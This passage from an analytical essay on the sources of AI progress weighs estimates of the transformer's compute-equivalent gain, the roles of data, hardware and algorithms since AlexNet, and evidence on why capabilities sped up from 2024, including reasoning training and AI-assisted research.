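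The group ran no experiments on datasets, and their total leaves out data quality, which may explain some of the remaining 6.5-fold gap to 22,000. The figure for Chinchilla scaling assumes that developers had followed the earlier 2020 rule. Ho and colleagues give some support for this, noting that GPT-3 and PaLM both used fewer than two tokens per parameter, close to what that rule recommended. For many models, though, nobody outside the company knows whether the developers followed it.

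The experiments are good evidence that transformers use extra compute better than this kind of LSTM. The 88% figure is much less certain, because it depends on curves that nobody has checked anywhere near 2023 scale.

### Why another estimate gives the transformer 7.2

Ho and colleagues estimated the transformer's contribution from published results rather than controlled experiments. They collected scores for about 230 language models on standard texts, mostly from earlier papers, and fitted an equation that predicts a model's loss from its size, the amount of training text and the publication date. They then adjusted the equation to allow for a difference between transformers and other models. Being a transformer reduced the loss by 4.6%, equivalent to multiplying compute by 7.2 (95% interval 3.3 to 45.7). That is about 20% of the gains on a log scale, since log 7.2 ÷ log 22,000 ≈ 0.2.

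This estimate differs from 352 mainly because the equation uses the same scaling exponents for every architecture. The transformer's gain can therefore hardly grow with compute, rising only from 6.6 at 10²² FLOP to 7.2 at 10²⁵. Ho and colleagues also tried equations in which the exponents change over time, and these fitted the results about equally well, so published scores alone can't show whether the transformer's advantage grows. Transformers also appeared while models were getting larger and other methods were improving, so their effects are hard to separate in historical data. The group says experiments are better suited to measuring individual innovations.

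They also used Shapley values to divide the credit between scale and algorithms. Between a 2012 language model and GPT-3, larger models and more text account for 81% of the improvement and algorithms for 19%. When the comparison starts from a 2018 transformer instead, algorithms account for 7%. These values come from the fitted equation rather than from models trained with every combination of scale and algorithms, so they depend on the equation's assumptions. They may also give the transformer too little credit if it was what let developers use so much extra compute effectively.

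Ho's group estimates that the transformer brought a 7.2-fold gain, but Gundlach and colleagues report that estimate as 60-fold, which is above the top of its interval. They also present their own 77-fold figure as only slightly higher than earlier estimates. The error probably comes from a background example in Ho's paper, which mentions Hernandez and Brown's finding that a 2017 transformer needed 61 times less compute than Seq2Seq, a 2014 system, to translate English into French equally well.

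That comparison covers three years of progress in translation, and the transformer was only part of it. Hernandez and Brown also compared the same transformer with GNMT, a translation system one year older, and found a 9-fold gain, which is close to Ho's central estimate of 7.2 but concerns a single task. The 77-fold figure is roughly ten times Ho's estimate, so the two methods' results differ much more than Gundlach's paper suggests.

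### Fast progress and no progress from the same models

When a gain depends on scale, the measured rate of progress depends on the baseline model. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a series of mixture-of-experts transformers, identical in design but trained with more compute each year. Their efficiency advantage over an LSTM grows by about 63% a year. Their advantage over an ordinary modern transformer stays at twofold, so measured against that baseline the growth rate is zero.

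Both figures are correct. The first measures how much harder it would have been to reach today's performance with LSTMs, while the second reflects that nobody in this example has invented anything new since the first model. A forecaster who took the 63% as the rate of new discoveries would be counting growth in compute as algorithmic progress.

Similar rates can also hide this kind of difference. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* compares three estimates in which the compute needed for a given performance halves every six to eight months. It argues that their apparent agreement is misleading, because two of the estimates are for training models and the third is for running them.

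Epoch AI helped produce the 22,000-fold estimate, but its later *The least understood driver of AI progress* says that much of the measured gain may come from scaling up a handful of scale-dependent changes, and that most software progress may really come from better data. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* argues that scale dependence is only weak evidence against using past algorithmic progress to predict the future, but stronger evidence that attempts to limit algorithmic progress will fail unless they also limit compute.

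Scale dependence also means that developers with large budgets benefit most. For a small model trained with 10¹⁶ FLOP, Gundlach and colleagues estimate that algorithms may have improved efficiency only about 20-fold, less than the 32-fold hardware improvement that Moore's law would bring over ten years. A laboratory that tests ideas only on small models may also discard promising ones, because an algorithm could make small models worse and large ones better.

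## Data sources and hardware as the enabling component

AlexNet, a neural network from the University of Toronto, won an image-recognition contest in 2012 by a wide margin and set off the boom in deep learning. Its makers combined a very large set of labelled photographs, two consumer graphics processors and a network design that was mostly decades old. People have since credited each of these components for the result.

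The photographs came from ImageNet, a hand-labelled collection. Contestants trained their programs on about 1.2 million images in 1,000 categories. The programs then made five guesses about each new image, and the organisers counted an error if all five were wrong. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) gives AlexNet's error rate as 16.4%, or 15.3% for a version with extra training images. The runner-up's error rate was 26.2%.

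### The size of AlexNet's jump

AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* compares AlexNet with the winners of the two earlier contests. The winning error rate had fallen from 28.2% in 2010 to 25.8% in 2011, or 2.4 points in a year. AlexNet cut it by another 9.4 points in one year, which would have taken 3.9 years at the earlier rate, so the discontinuity is about 3 years.

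Removing one percentage point from an error rate of 50% is much easier than removing one from 2%, so it is odd to expect a steady fall in percentage points. AI Impacts therefore repeated the calculation using the logarithm and the reciprocal of the error rate.

| Measure | 2010 | 2011 | 2012 | Discontinuity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error rate (%) | 28.2 | 25.8 | 16.4 | 3 years |
| Logarithm of error rate (base 2) | 4.82 | 4.69 | 4.04 | 4 years |
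| 1 ÷ error rate | 0.035 | 0.039 | 0.061 | 6 years |

All three figures are below AI Impacts' ten-year threshold, but they depend on a single year's change. If the 2011 winner had scored 27% instead of 25.8%, the first figure would be about 8 years.

Progress also sped up after AlexNet. According to *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), the winning error rate was 6.7% in 2014, 3.57% in 2015 and 2.25% in 2017, compared with about 5% for a trained person. In relative terms, the error rate fell by about 9% between 2010 and 2011 and by about a third a year between 2012 and 2017. AlexNet therefore looks like a sudden drop in the error rate followed by faster yearly improvement, although the earlier rate of improvement is based on only one year.

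### Three explanations of one result

PASCAL VOC, an older contest of the same kind, offered 19,737 images in 20 categories in 2010. AlexNet had 60 million parameters, or about 50 for each ImageNet training image. With PASCAL's images it would have had about 3,000 for each, enough to memorise them without learning to recognise new ones. Without ImageNet, AlexNet would probably have done well in training and badly in the test. Few people saw the need for so many images at the time. Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise* quotes Fei-Fei Li, who led ImageNet: "Pre-ImageNet, people did not believe in data." But the images were not enough by themselves, since every contestant had them and no other team got its error rate below 25% in the first three contests.

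Without graphics processors (GPUs), the capability gains would probably have come later or cost more, because ordinary processors can do the same arithmetic more slowly. *The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020) reports that Google used 16,000 processor cores in 2012 to train a network that could classify cats, and that a year later another group did the same task with four GPUs and two ordinary cores. The core counts exaggerate the difference, since each GPU contains many small processing units, but a university group could have built the second system. GPUs alone were not enough, since Hooker cites researchers who used them for neural networks from 2004 onwards.

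The network design was older still. Hooker dates deep convolutional networks, which look for the same small patterns in every part of an image, to 1982. By 1989 researchers had combined them with backpropagation, the standard method for working out how to adjust each parameter. AlexNet also had some newer parts. Its paper, *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, mentions a type of artificial neuron that made training faster and a step to reduce memorisation. The best evidence that the method mattered is the runner-up's result. Its makers had the same training images and could have bought the same processors, but its error rate of 26.2% was slightly worse than the previous year's winning score.

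Whether method or data and hardware gets the credit for AlexNet's success depends on the comparison. AlexNet differed from its 2012 rivals mainly in method, but from the convolutional networks of 1989 mainly in data and computing power, which is why the breakthrough came in 2012 and not twenty years earlier. Data and computing power had both grown enormously since 1989, so comparing AlexNet with the earlier networks can't separate their effects.

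Better algorithms also mattered after 2012. The ImageNet contest's training set stayed about the same size while the error rate fell from 16.4% to 2.25%, so more contest data can't explain the fall, though more compute explains part of it. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* estimates that better algorithms for ImageNet were equivalent to doubling compute every nine months. Hernandez and Brown's 44-fold gain between 2012 and 2019 implies a slower doubling, about every 15 months. In other fields, *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace, 2013) found that gains from algorithms were roughly 50 to 100% as large as gains from hardware and tended to arrive in small steps.

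### Three years from the dataset, eighteen from the algorithm

Alexander Wissner-Gross argued around 2016 that data might be the limiting factor in AI generally. His Edge essay, *Datasets Over Algorithms*, lists six famous advances and how long each came after its main algorithm and its main dataset.

| Advance | Years since algorithm | Years since dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Recognition of spontaneous speech, 1994 | 10 | 3 |
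| Deep Blue's defeat of the chess champion, 1997 | 14 | 6 |
| Google's Arabic and Chinese translation, 2005 | 17 | 0 |
| IBM Watson's victory at *Jeopardy!*, 2011 | 20 | 1 |
| GoogLeNet's image recognition, 2014 | 25 | 4 |
| DeepMind's Atari games, 2015 | 23 | 2 |
| Average | 18.2 | 2.7 |

Wissner-Gross suggested that the algorithms behind breakthroughs often already exist in old papers, and that researchers need a large, good dataset to show what the algorithms can do. AlexNet fits this pattern well. But he dated algorithms from their earliest predecessors and some datasets from their latest versions. He treated GoogLeNet's algorithm as 25 years old, but it was a new variant that made fewer than half as many errors as AlexNet. For Watson, whose documents included Wikipedia, he counted from a 2010 update, although Wikipedia began in 2001. Counting from Wikipedia's launch would raise the average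 delay between dataset and breakthrough from 2.7 years to 4.2.

The choice of cases also guarantees some of the short delays. Nobody could reach near-human accuracy on ImageNet before ImageNet existed, or master a collection of Atari games before somebody released it. Google gathered its translation data in the same year as its result. A company building a translation system would naturally collect data for it, so the delay of zero doesn't show that Google had been waiting for the data.

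A fair test would take all the large datasets of a period, including failures and disappointments, and count how many led to an advance within three years. TinyImages, for example, had 80 million images in 2008, far more than ImageNet, but Russakovsky and colleagues note that nobody had checked its labels and many were wrong. Wissner-Gross also left out the age of the hardware. The computers in these projects were probably about as new as the data, so the same reasoning would make hardware a limiting factor too.

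He thought that, with the right training data, existing algorithms and hardware might let machines pass standardised exams or write long creative works within a few years. Language models did learn to pass exams, but their developers used the transformer, introduced in 2017, and far more compute than anyone had used when he wrote.

### Training old and new models on old and new data

Experiments can separate the effects of data and method more cleanly than dates can. Patel and Han, whose experiment Dwarkesh Podcast published in September 2026, attributed a 12-fold gain in efficiency to better data and a 3.7-fold gain to better models. They took one training recipe and one collection of text for each year from 2019 to 2025 and trained all 49 combinations with about 3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP each. They also used budgets from 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁹ FLOP to plot score against compute, looking for the best balance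 between model size and amount of text at each budget. The scores came from ten fairly easy tests, mostly multiple-choice.

OpenWebText, a 2019 collection, contained about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. For UltraFineWeb, a 2025 collection, a classifier selected pages from the whole web that were likely to improve a model.

Patel and Han describe the gain from data as 3.24 times the gain from models, which is data's 12-fold gain divided by the models' 3.7-fold gain. On a log scale, data accounts for about 66% of the total gain and models for 34%, so data contributed roughly twice as much.

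The largest of these runs used about 1/300,000 as much compute as the pretraining of DeepSeek-V3. Patel and Han give two reasons why model improvements might matter more at larger scale. First, a small model can't store much information, so its training text has to be well chosen, while a large model may learn more from a bigger and messier collection. Second, many model improvements prevent problems that appear only in large training runs, such as numbers that grow out of control or chips that run out of memory. Developers couldn't train a large model without these improvements, even though they may do little for a small one.

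The results also depend on the tests. The Pile, a varied collection that includes scientific papers, patents and program code, appeared to be worse than OpenWebText, perhaps because the tests reward knowledge of ordinary English prose. At the largest budget, one newer recipe scored below the 2019 recipe on the tests but predicted unseen text better. One reader objected that Patel and Han should have compared the models by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next token. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* argues for the same measure, which OpenAI has long used to track its own pretraining. Patel and Han had avoided perplexity because their models learned from different texts, and any text chosen for the comparison would favour the collections most like it. That is a good reason, but multiple-choice tests also favour some collections over others, so the 12-fold figure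 applies to this kind of test and not to capability in general.

Open models trail the best closed ones by only about four months. In Dwarkesh Podcast's *The sample efficiency black hole*, Patel says he thinks this is because rivals can collect a model's answers through its public interface and train on them, but can't copy its architecture or training settings this way. However, the answers reflect everything that made the model good, including its architecture, so a rival who trains on them benefits from that architecture without knowing what it is. Fast copying therefore doesn't show where the original gain came from.

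*Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) gave a similar account of the preceding years, but also described signs that algorithms were starting to contribute more, including a new form of attention at DeepSeek and an optimiser called Muon.

### How much datasets differ

*DataComp-LM* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2024) tested data at a larger scale, changing only the training text while keeping the architecture and training settings fixed at each model size. The table shows scores for models with about 7 billion parameters, each trained on about 140 billion tokens. Each score is an average over 22 tests, scaled so that guessing scores 0 and perfect answers score 100.

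| Dataset | Score |
|---|---|
| C4 | 34.2 |
| Dolma | 35.0 |
| RedPajama | 35.3 |
| RefinedWeb | 36.9 |
| FineWeb-Edu | 38.7 |
| DCLM-Baseline | 44.1 |

The group made the last dataset itself, from a pool of 240 trillion tokens of web text. The key step was to rate every page with a simple classifier, based on its words and pairs of words, and keep the top 10%. The score depended heavily on the classifier's own training examples. In a preliminary version of the test, it was 35.7 when the examples of good pages came from Wikipedia and 41.0 when they were answers to instructions and popular explanations from Reddit. Applying such a classifier takes little compute compared with training a large model, but finding a good one took more, as the group ran 416 experiments in all.

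A model trained on 140 billion tokens of DCLM-Baseline beat a same-sized model trained on 280 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu on all three of the group's main measures. The better data therefore gave a compute-equivalent gain of more than twofold.

Comparisons with Meta's models suggest a larger gain. The group's model, trained on 280 billion tokens, almost matched Llama 2 on the 22 tests and beat it by 5 points on MMLU, using a seventh of the compute. A longer training run came close to Llama 3 with 6.6 times less compute. But Meta's models differed in more than their data, so these figures are less reliable than the comparison with FineWeb-Edu.

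Li and colleagues also checked whether the new dataset contained the test questions. When they removed text that overlapped with MMLU and retrained, the score rose slightly, from 51.8% to 52.7%, so leaked questions probably don't explain the gain. The benefit of better data also showed no sign of shrinking as models grew. DCLM-Baseline led RefinedWeb by 6.0 points at 1.4 billion parameters and by 7.2 points at 7 billion. Both models are small by current standards, and the group could not study how much results varied between repeated runs.

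Better data can bring a large gain without any change to the model. But the gain here came from better selection of web pages that were mostly available already, and Patel and Han's figures average about 1.5-fold a year. That looks more like steady progress than a jump from one new source.

### Program code and reasoning

In 2022, some researchers suggested that language models had learned to reason from a single data source, program code. This is plausible because a program sets out a task in explicit steps, with later steps depending on earlier ones. But comparing released models can't establish it, since models trained on more code usually differ in other ways too. A controlled test would train two models on the same number of tokens, replace some of one model's prose with code, and compare them on reasoning problems that involve no programming.

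A related experiment by Li and colleagues shows why the result might depend on the rest of the data. They replaced a third of the web text with a mixture of Wikipedia, books, Stack Exchange, scientific papers and code from GitHub. This raised the score by 2.2 points when the web text came from C4, but lowered it by 1.2 points when it came from DCLM-Baseline. A new source can look valuable mainly because the text it replaces is poor. The experiment doesn't isolate code from the other four sources, and the tests covered much more than reasoning, so it neither confirms nor refutes the hypothesis.

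Li and colleagues included separate collections of code and mathematics in their longest training run, but the resulting model was still weaker in those subjects than comparable models. They attribute this to their focus on language understanding. Even if code helps with reasoning, adding some of it is not enough to make a model good at mathematics.

### The hardware lottery

Hooker uses the term "hardware lottery" for cases in which a research idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than the alternatives. In her account, neural networks lost out for decades. They mainly multiply matrices, which are large tables of numbers. An ordinary processor fetches those numbers from memory through a single narrow channel, so it spends much of its time waiting. Engineers built special chips for neural networks in the 1980s and 1990s, but no consumer market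 existed to pay for their development.

Video games later provided a real hardware overhang. GPUs can do many simple calculations at once, which suits both graphics and matrix multiplication. According to Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026), manufacturers were making close to 100 million GPUs a year, mostly for games, before the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. AI developers could therefore draw on an industry that other customers had paid to build.

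Hooker thinks most computing breakthroughs need several things to go right at once, and that a deficiency in any one is enough to cause failure. This is close to the lowest-score rule, with hardware as the component that held neural networks back.

It is harder to show that hardware has held back a better idea, because ideas that lose out are never fully tested. Hooker's main modern example is capsule networks, an image-recognition design meant to handle rotated objects better. They run reasonably well on ordinary processors but very badly on GPUs and Google's AI chips. That makes them expensive to develop, but it doesn't show that they would have beaten other networks on suitable hardware, and Hooker accepts that this is hard to assess. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) raises the same worry about transformers. If chip designers optimise for them, researchers may neglect alternatives such as text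 diffusion, in which a model refines a whole passage over several rounds.

### Matrix units, low precision and faster use of memory

A single chip feature could decide which of two designs trains faster. Matrix units, for example, are circuits that multiply blocks of numbers together much faster than general-purpose circuits can. Suppose design A takes 90 hours to train on matrix multiplication and 10 hours on everything else. Design B does the same job in about 33 hours, and only a fifth of that is matrix multiplication. A new chip then makes matrix multiplication ten times faster.

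| Design | Hours on the old chip | Hours on the new chip |
|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 19 |
| B | 33 | 27 |

On a new chip with matrix units, design A becomes more than five times faster and overtakes B, although neither design has changed. A researcher who started work after the chip came out would see only that A was better. The matrix units have made A cheaper to train without giving it any new ability, and its developers can spend the savings on a larger model.

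Low-precision arithmetic also makes training cheaper. Switching an H100 from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers halves the memory per number but at most doubles the operations per second. The compute a dollar buys grows about 1.3-fold a year, so a doubling equals less than three years of ordinary progress. A ten-year discontinuity in the price of compute would require a single improvement of about 14-fold.

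FlashAttention is software that makes better use of a GPU's memory. A transformer's attention mechanism computes a score for each pair of tokens, so the number of scores grows with the square of the text's length. A text of 2,000 tokens needs up to 4 million scores, and one of 100,000 tokens needs up to 10 billion. At two bytes each, 10 billion scores would fill 20 gigabytes, and a model repeats the calculation many times in each layer. FlashAttention works on small blocks that fit in the chip's fastest memory, so it gets the same result as standard attention, apart from rounding, without ever storing the full set of scores.

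Of the three features, FlashAttention most plausibly enabled something new, because work on long texts can become practical when the full table no longer has to fit in memory. Patel and Han include it among the improvements that mainly helped by making larger amounts of compute usable. Their experiment could not have measured that benefit, since it limited texts to 2,048 tokens and counted arithmetic operations instead of hours.

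Any compute-equivalent gain measured in FLOP also largely misses the benefit of matrix units, low precision and FlashAttention. These mainly change how quickly a chip does arithmetic, not how much arithmetic a model needs, so each would have a gain of about 1. Their benefit appears instead as growth in compute, mixed with the effect of buying more chips. Second Thoughts estimates that the world's supply of AI computing capacity has grown 1,000-fold since the start of 2022. That is about ten doublings, and a switch from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers could account for only one of them.

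## Why progress sped up in 2024

The best AI models have improved faster since 2024, and many people credit one component, reasoning training. Epoch AI measured the change on its Capabilities Index (ECI), using 149 models released between December 2021 and December 2025. The highest score rose by about 8 points a year until April 2024 and by about 15 points a year after that. Epoch AI also estimates that growth in METR's time horizon sped up by 40% from October 2024. If the horizon had been doubling every seven months, a 40% acceleration would make it double every five.

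The two measures support each other less than they seem to. Both rely heavily on programming and mathematics tasks that a computer can mark, so anything that helped models with such tasks would have raised both measures.

### How analysts date a change of pace

To look for a change, Epoch AI fitted a line with one bend to the record-setting scores:

score = a + b × t + c × max(0, t − k)

Here t is time and k is the date of the bend. Before k, the last term is zero and the score rises by b points a year. After k, the score rises by b + c points a year. Epoch AI tried 5,000 possible dates, fitted the line for each one to minimize the total squared error, and kept the date with the smallest total. That date was 8 April 2024, with the score rising by 8.3 points a year before it and 15.5 after.

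A bent line nearly always fits better than a straight one because it has two more adjustable numbers. The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) corrects for this by adding a penalty for each adjustable number. The bent line had a BIC of 47.0, compared with 50.4 for the straight line (lower is better). Epoch AI converts the difference into a Bayes factor of 5.7, meaning that the scores are nearly six times more likely if the rate changed than if it stayed constant. This is fair evidence of a speed-up but far from proof. When Epoch AI repeated the comparison on 2,000 random resamples of the record-setting models, the bent line had the lower BIC in about 80% of them.

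The date is less certain. Only 17 models set records in the period, and the 90% interval for the bend runs from 17 March 2023 to 19 August 2024. If the two rates stayed the same, shifting the bend by three months would move the later part of the line by only 1.8 points, while GPT-4o's score has a 90% interval about 13 points wide. The interval for the size of the speed-up is also wide, from 1.3-fold to 3.1-fold. Epoch AI adds that its scores for pre-2023 models, which help determine the earlier rate, are very uncertain.

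Other people who fitted bent lines to METR's data found an earlier bend than Epoch AI, which dated it to October 2024. One independent analyst fitted a bent line thousands of times, each time leaving out a random fifth of the record-setting models. The middle half of the resulting dates fell between late February and early May 2024, and 95% came before the middle of May. Korenblit, whose model allows for errors in the estimated human completion times, also found a bend in early 2024 but thought a straight line fitted almost equally well.

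### Eight curves and four measures

Progress could also have been accelerating smoothly for years, in which case there is no bend to explain. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested this by comparing eight curves on four measures of capability. These were the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index combining several mathematics tests, and a measure based on WeirdML V2, a test in which models write code for machine-learning problems.

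To put different mathematics tests on one scale, Epoch AI estimated the models' abilities and the questions' difficulties together, with this formula:

chance of a correct answer = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

In this formula, θ is the model's ability and b is the question's difficulty. When they are equal, the model has a 50% chance of answering correctly. The number a measures how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. Researchers can then compare a model that took only the hard tests with one that took only the easy ones, as long as some models took both.

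| Curve | Score at time t | What it would mean |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | a + bt | Progress never sped up |
| Reasoning split | One line for reasoning models, another for the rest | A new kind of model brought a jump, a new rate or both |
| Bent line | Two lines that meet, or one straight line | The rate changed on some date |
| Log-augmented line | a + t(b + c ln t) | The rate has risen, but ever more slowly |
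| Quadratic | a + bt + ct² | The rate rises by the same amount each year |
| Power law | a + b(t + t₀)^p | The rate keeps rising, at a pace set by p |
| Exponential | a + be^(ct) | The rate rises by the same percentage each year |
| Hyperbola | a + b ÷ (t₀ − t) | Scores shoot up towards a fixed date |

Epoch AI judged the curves by how well they forecast. It hid the later results, fitted each curve to the earlier ones, and measured how far the curve missed the scores of the next six months. It then revealed one more result and repeated the process. Extra parameters don't automatically help a curve on this test, because a curve that fits noise usually forecasts badly. Epoch AI reached the same main conclusions with each of the four ways it prepared the data. One of them filled in a value for every day between records, so that a burst of releases wouldn't look like faster progress.

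On the ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index, the reasoning split gave the best forecasts overall. Reasoning models had jumped above the old trend and then improved two to three times as fast. But several of the smoothly accelerating curves also did well on each measure, and the reasoning split benefited from hindsight. Epoch AI chose the dividing line in 2026, when it was well known that reasoning models had pulled ahead. A forecaster in the summer of 2024 would have had no reasoning models to fit.

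Progress on WeirdML showed no sign of acceleration, and a single straight line fitted the results best. Models get five attempts to submit working code and can't use outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that developers have not aimed their reinforcement learning at working under such tight limits. That would make the acceleration narrower than the ECI implies, because the subjects that sped up, mathematics and programming, are the ones developers targeted. However, WeirdML has only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so it could easily miss a real change.

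A later Epoch AI fit, to data from September 2026, shows how much the jump and the new rate each contributed. On 12 September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, the line for reasoning models stood at 137.3 and the line for other models at 132.6. The gap of 4.7 points equals about nine months of progress at the non-reasoning rate. The line for reasoning models also rose nearly 8 points a year faster, which widened the gap by another 4.7 points in a little over seven months.

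### A bend that seems to come too early

Most of the fitted dates fall before that release. Epoch AI's 90% interval for the bend in the ECI lies entirely before it, but ends less than a month earlier. This timing seems to rule out reasoning models as the cause, because the change began before anyone could use them.

But the method has a bias that weakens this objection. The two parts of a bent line have to meet, so the line can't show a jump. If scores jump and then rise faster, the best-fitting bent line has to steepen before the jump to reach the higher scores. Epoch AI's two trend lines give a sense of the effect's size. Extended backwards, the line for reasoning models meets the line for other models in early February 2024, seven months before the first reasoning model. A bent line made from those two lines would turn in February, although nothing changed until September. A fitted date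 in April is therefore compatible with a change that began with o1-preview.

The progress of non-reasoning models is a more serious problem for the single-cause explanation. The table shows time horizons from METR's original task set, which Epoch AI used to analyze the bend.

| Model | Release | Reasoning model | Time horizon in minutes | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | No | 5 | 2–10 |
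| GPT-4 Turbo | November 2023 | No | 9 | 4–16 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | No | 19 | 9–34 |
| o1-preview | September 2024 | Yes | 22 | 12–41 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, new version | October 2024 | No | 30 | 14–59 |
| o1 | December 2024 | Yes | 39 | 18–84 |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet doubled the record time horizon three months before o1-preview came out, and its October version had a longer horizon than o1-preview. The intervals overlap too much to say which model was better, but o1-preview doesn't stand out despite being a reasoning model. Most other non-reasoning models did much worse. The November 2024 version of GPT-4o had a horizon of only 9 minutes, so the early speed-up on this measure depends largely on Anthropic's changes to one model.

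Epoch AI's rate of 6 ECI points a year for non-reasoning models averages a very slow year and a fast one. Between GPT-4 in March 2023 and Claude 3 Opus in February 2024, the best non-reasoning score rose by 0.3 points. Over the next year it rose by 11 points, reaching 137.6 with GPT-4.5, and 3.5 of those points came before July 2024. The slow year may partly reflect GPT-4's large lead over its rivals, and GPT-4.5 benefited from a very large pretraining run. Even so, non-reasoning models seem to have sped up as well, to a rate not far below the 14 points a year of reasoning models.

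Some of these models may have benefited indirectly from reasoning training. Epoch AI notes that DeepSeek-V3, which it classes as a non-reasoning model, was trained partly on answers from an early version of the reasoning model R1. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was unusually good at programming, and some observers suspected that Anthropic had trained it with reinforcement learning on tasks a computer can check, without teaching it to reason at length. If they are right, reinforcement learning may have started the acceleration before models began using long chains of thought.

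In its September 2026 analysis, Epoch AI also counts every model released after GPT-4.5 as a reasoning model, so the non-reasoning line ends in February 2025. Nobody knows how fast the best models would have improved since then without reasoning training.

### Several changes in the same few months

Epoch AI acknowledges that "reasoning" is a label for several changes that happened together. Within a few months, developers began using more reinforcement learning after pretraining, models began writing long chains of thought, and companies spent more compute on each answer. A trend line can show that models with all these features improved faster, but not how much each feature contributed.

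The independent analyst who refitted METR's data tried to find the cause by elimination. Reinforcement learning from human ratings didn't fit, because InstructGPT had used it in 2022. A secret technique seemed unlikely, because anything important enough to change the trend permanently would have become common knowledge. That left chains of thought, although progress sped up months before o1-preview. The analyst then fitted separate lines to models with and without chains of thought, including models that had set no record, and concluded that the results were good evidence that chains of thought were the cause. The analyst also acknowledged that companies might have moved a lot of compute into reinforcement learning at the same time.

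The argument about secrecy is the weakest of these. Companies can keep an important method to themselves for a while, and Anthropic has declined to describe the research behind one of its largest gains of 2026. The list of candidates was also short. For example, it left out better training data, which mattered more than better models in Patel and Han's small-scale experiments and might well have raised the scores of both reasoning and non-reasoning models.

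### A tenfold gain with a hundredfold range

No leading developer has published ablations that separate these components, but Epoch AI used released models to roughly estimate the combined effect of reasoning training and longer thinking. It fitted an S-shaped curve to the pretraining compute and test scores of OpenAI's GPT models, then used the curve to calculate o1's compute-equivalent gain over GPT-4o.

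The gain on GPQA Diamond's science questions was about 9. Epoch AI repeated the calculation for two mathematics tests and for other pairs of models, including Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The gains ranged from 1 to 100, with a central estimate of about 10, which is large given that the extra training took relatively little compute.

Epoch AI thinks the gain may exceed the transformer's on these tests. That is consistent with Ho and colleagues' estimate for the transformer, but not with Gundlach and colleagues' much larger estimates for 2017 and 2023 scale.

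Claude 3.7 Sonnet's improvement over Claude 3.5 Sonnet can be partly separated into the effects of new training and longer thinking, because users can switch its extended reasoning on or off. The gain with extended reasoning off reflects mainly the new training, and switching it on adds the effect of longer thinking. Epoch AI found that the two contributed about equally on a log scale. If the total gain were tenfold, each would contribute a factor of about 3.2, because 3.2 × 3.2 ≈ 10. However, even with extended reasoning off, Claude 3.7 Sonnet generated two to three times as many tokens as its predecessor, so the share credited to training includes some longer thinking. The split also depends on how long users let the model think, since versions with a larger token allowance tended to show larger gains.

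Epoch AI calls parts of its own method "quite suspicious". It had few models to work with, and some models' training data may have included the test questions. Its pairings of reasoning models with earlier models are also partly guesses. OpenAI may have built o3 from GPT-4.1 instead of GPT-4o, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet may differ from Claude 3.5 Sonnet in more than its reasoning training.

Another problem probably makes the estimate too low. Newer GPT models had better pretraining methods as well as more compute, but the fitted curve attributes the whole improvement to compute. This overstates the effect of compute, so a smaller multiple appears enough to match o1.

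The largest gains also correspond to pretraining runs many orders of magnitude bigger than today's, which nobody could carry out because there isn't enough text.

The benefit of reasoning training was fairly wide but uneven. Epoch AI compared reasoning models with their non-reasoning counterparts on every benchmark for which it had results from both. The reasoning models showed essentially no improvement on about 10% of the benchmarks and gained more than 5 percentage points on most of the others. They did little better at writing fiction or guessing where a photograph was taken. They also did well on a test of open-ended creative answers, which suggests that reasoning training doesn't help only where a computer can check the answer. Benchmarks mostly consist of questions with definite answers, so the share of real work that benefits could be a good deal smaller than the share of benchmarks.

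A tenfold gain explains the jump better than it explains the faster rate of progress, because a one-time gain would have raised capabilities without changing how fast they improved afterward. A faster rate requires something that keeps growing, and spending on reinforcement learning did grow, for example between o1 and o3. The evidence therefore fits a cheap discovery that caused a jump, followed by expensive scaling that kept progress fast. A forecaster who extends the faster trend is assuming that this scaling will continue, however much the original discovery contributed.

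### What developers credit for the gains of 2026

By 2026, another possible cause of faster progress was that AI systems were speeding up AI research. In the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, its report on the model's abilities and risks, Anthropic introduced a test for whether AI had doubled the pace of progress, fitting two years' worth of improvement into one.

Anthropic built its own version of the ECI from about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them private. It fitted two lines to the scores of its record-setting models and divided the slope of the later line by that of the earlier one. The ratio was between 1.86 and 4.3, depending on which of three earlier models marked the start of the later line. This suggests that progress had sped up, but Mythos Preview's score was very uncertain because few of the benchmarks were hard enough for it. METR has a similar problem.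 *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) warns that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure.

The ratio can't show why progress sped up, so Anthropic relied on other evidence on whether AI was responsible. It interviewed the people behind the advances it could identify, and they said the AI models available at the time had given them no significant help. Anthropic therefore credits human research. It considers the interviews its most direct evidence, but also the hardest to back up in public, because it wants to keep the research details secret. It gave outside reviewers more information.

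Anthropic also asked its technical staff how much more productive Mythos Preview made them. Their answers varied widely and averaged about fourfold. The company estimates that this would speed up overall progress by less than a factor of two, because testing new ideas still takes compute, and that doubling the pace would take a productivity gain roughly ten times as large, or about 40-fold. If progress rises as some fixed power of productivity, a fourfold gain would then speed it up by only about 30%. Staff had credited the model with several major research contributions in its first weeks. On closer inspection, some were smaller than claimed, and in others the model had carried out a person's plan.

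Even if all this is right, it applies only to the work that went into Mythos Preview. Anthropic points out that the model's own effect on research could appear only in later models.

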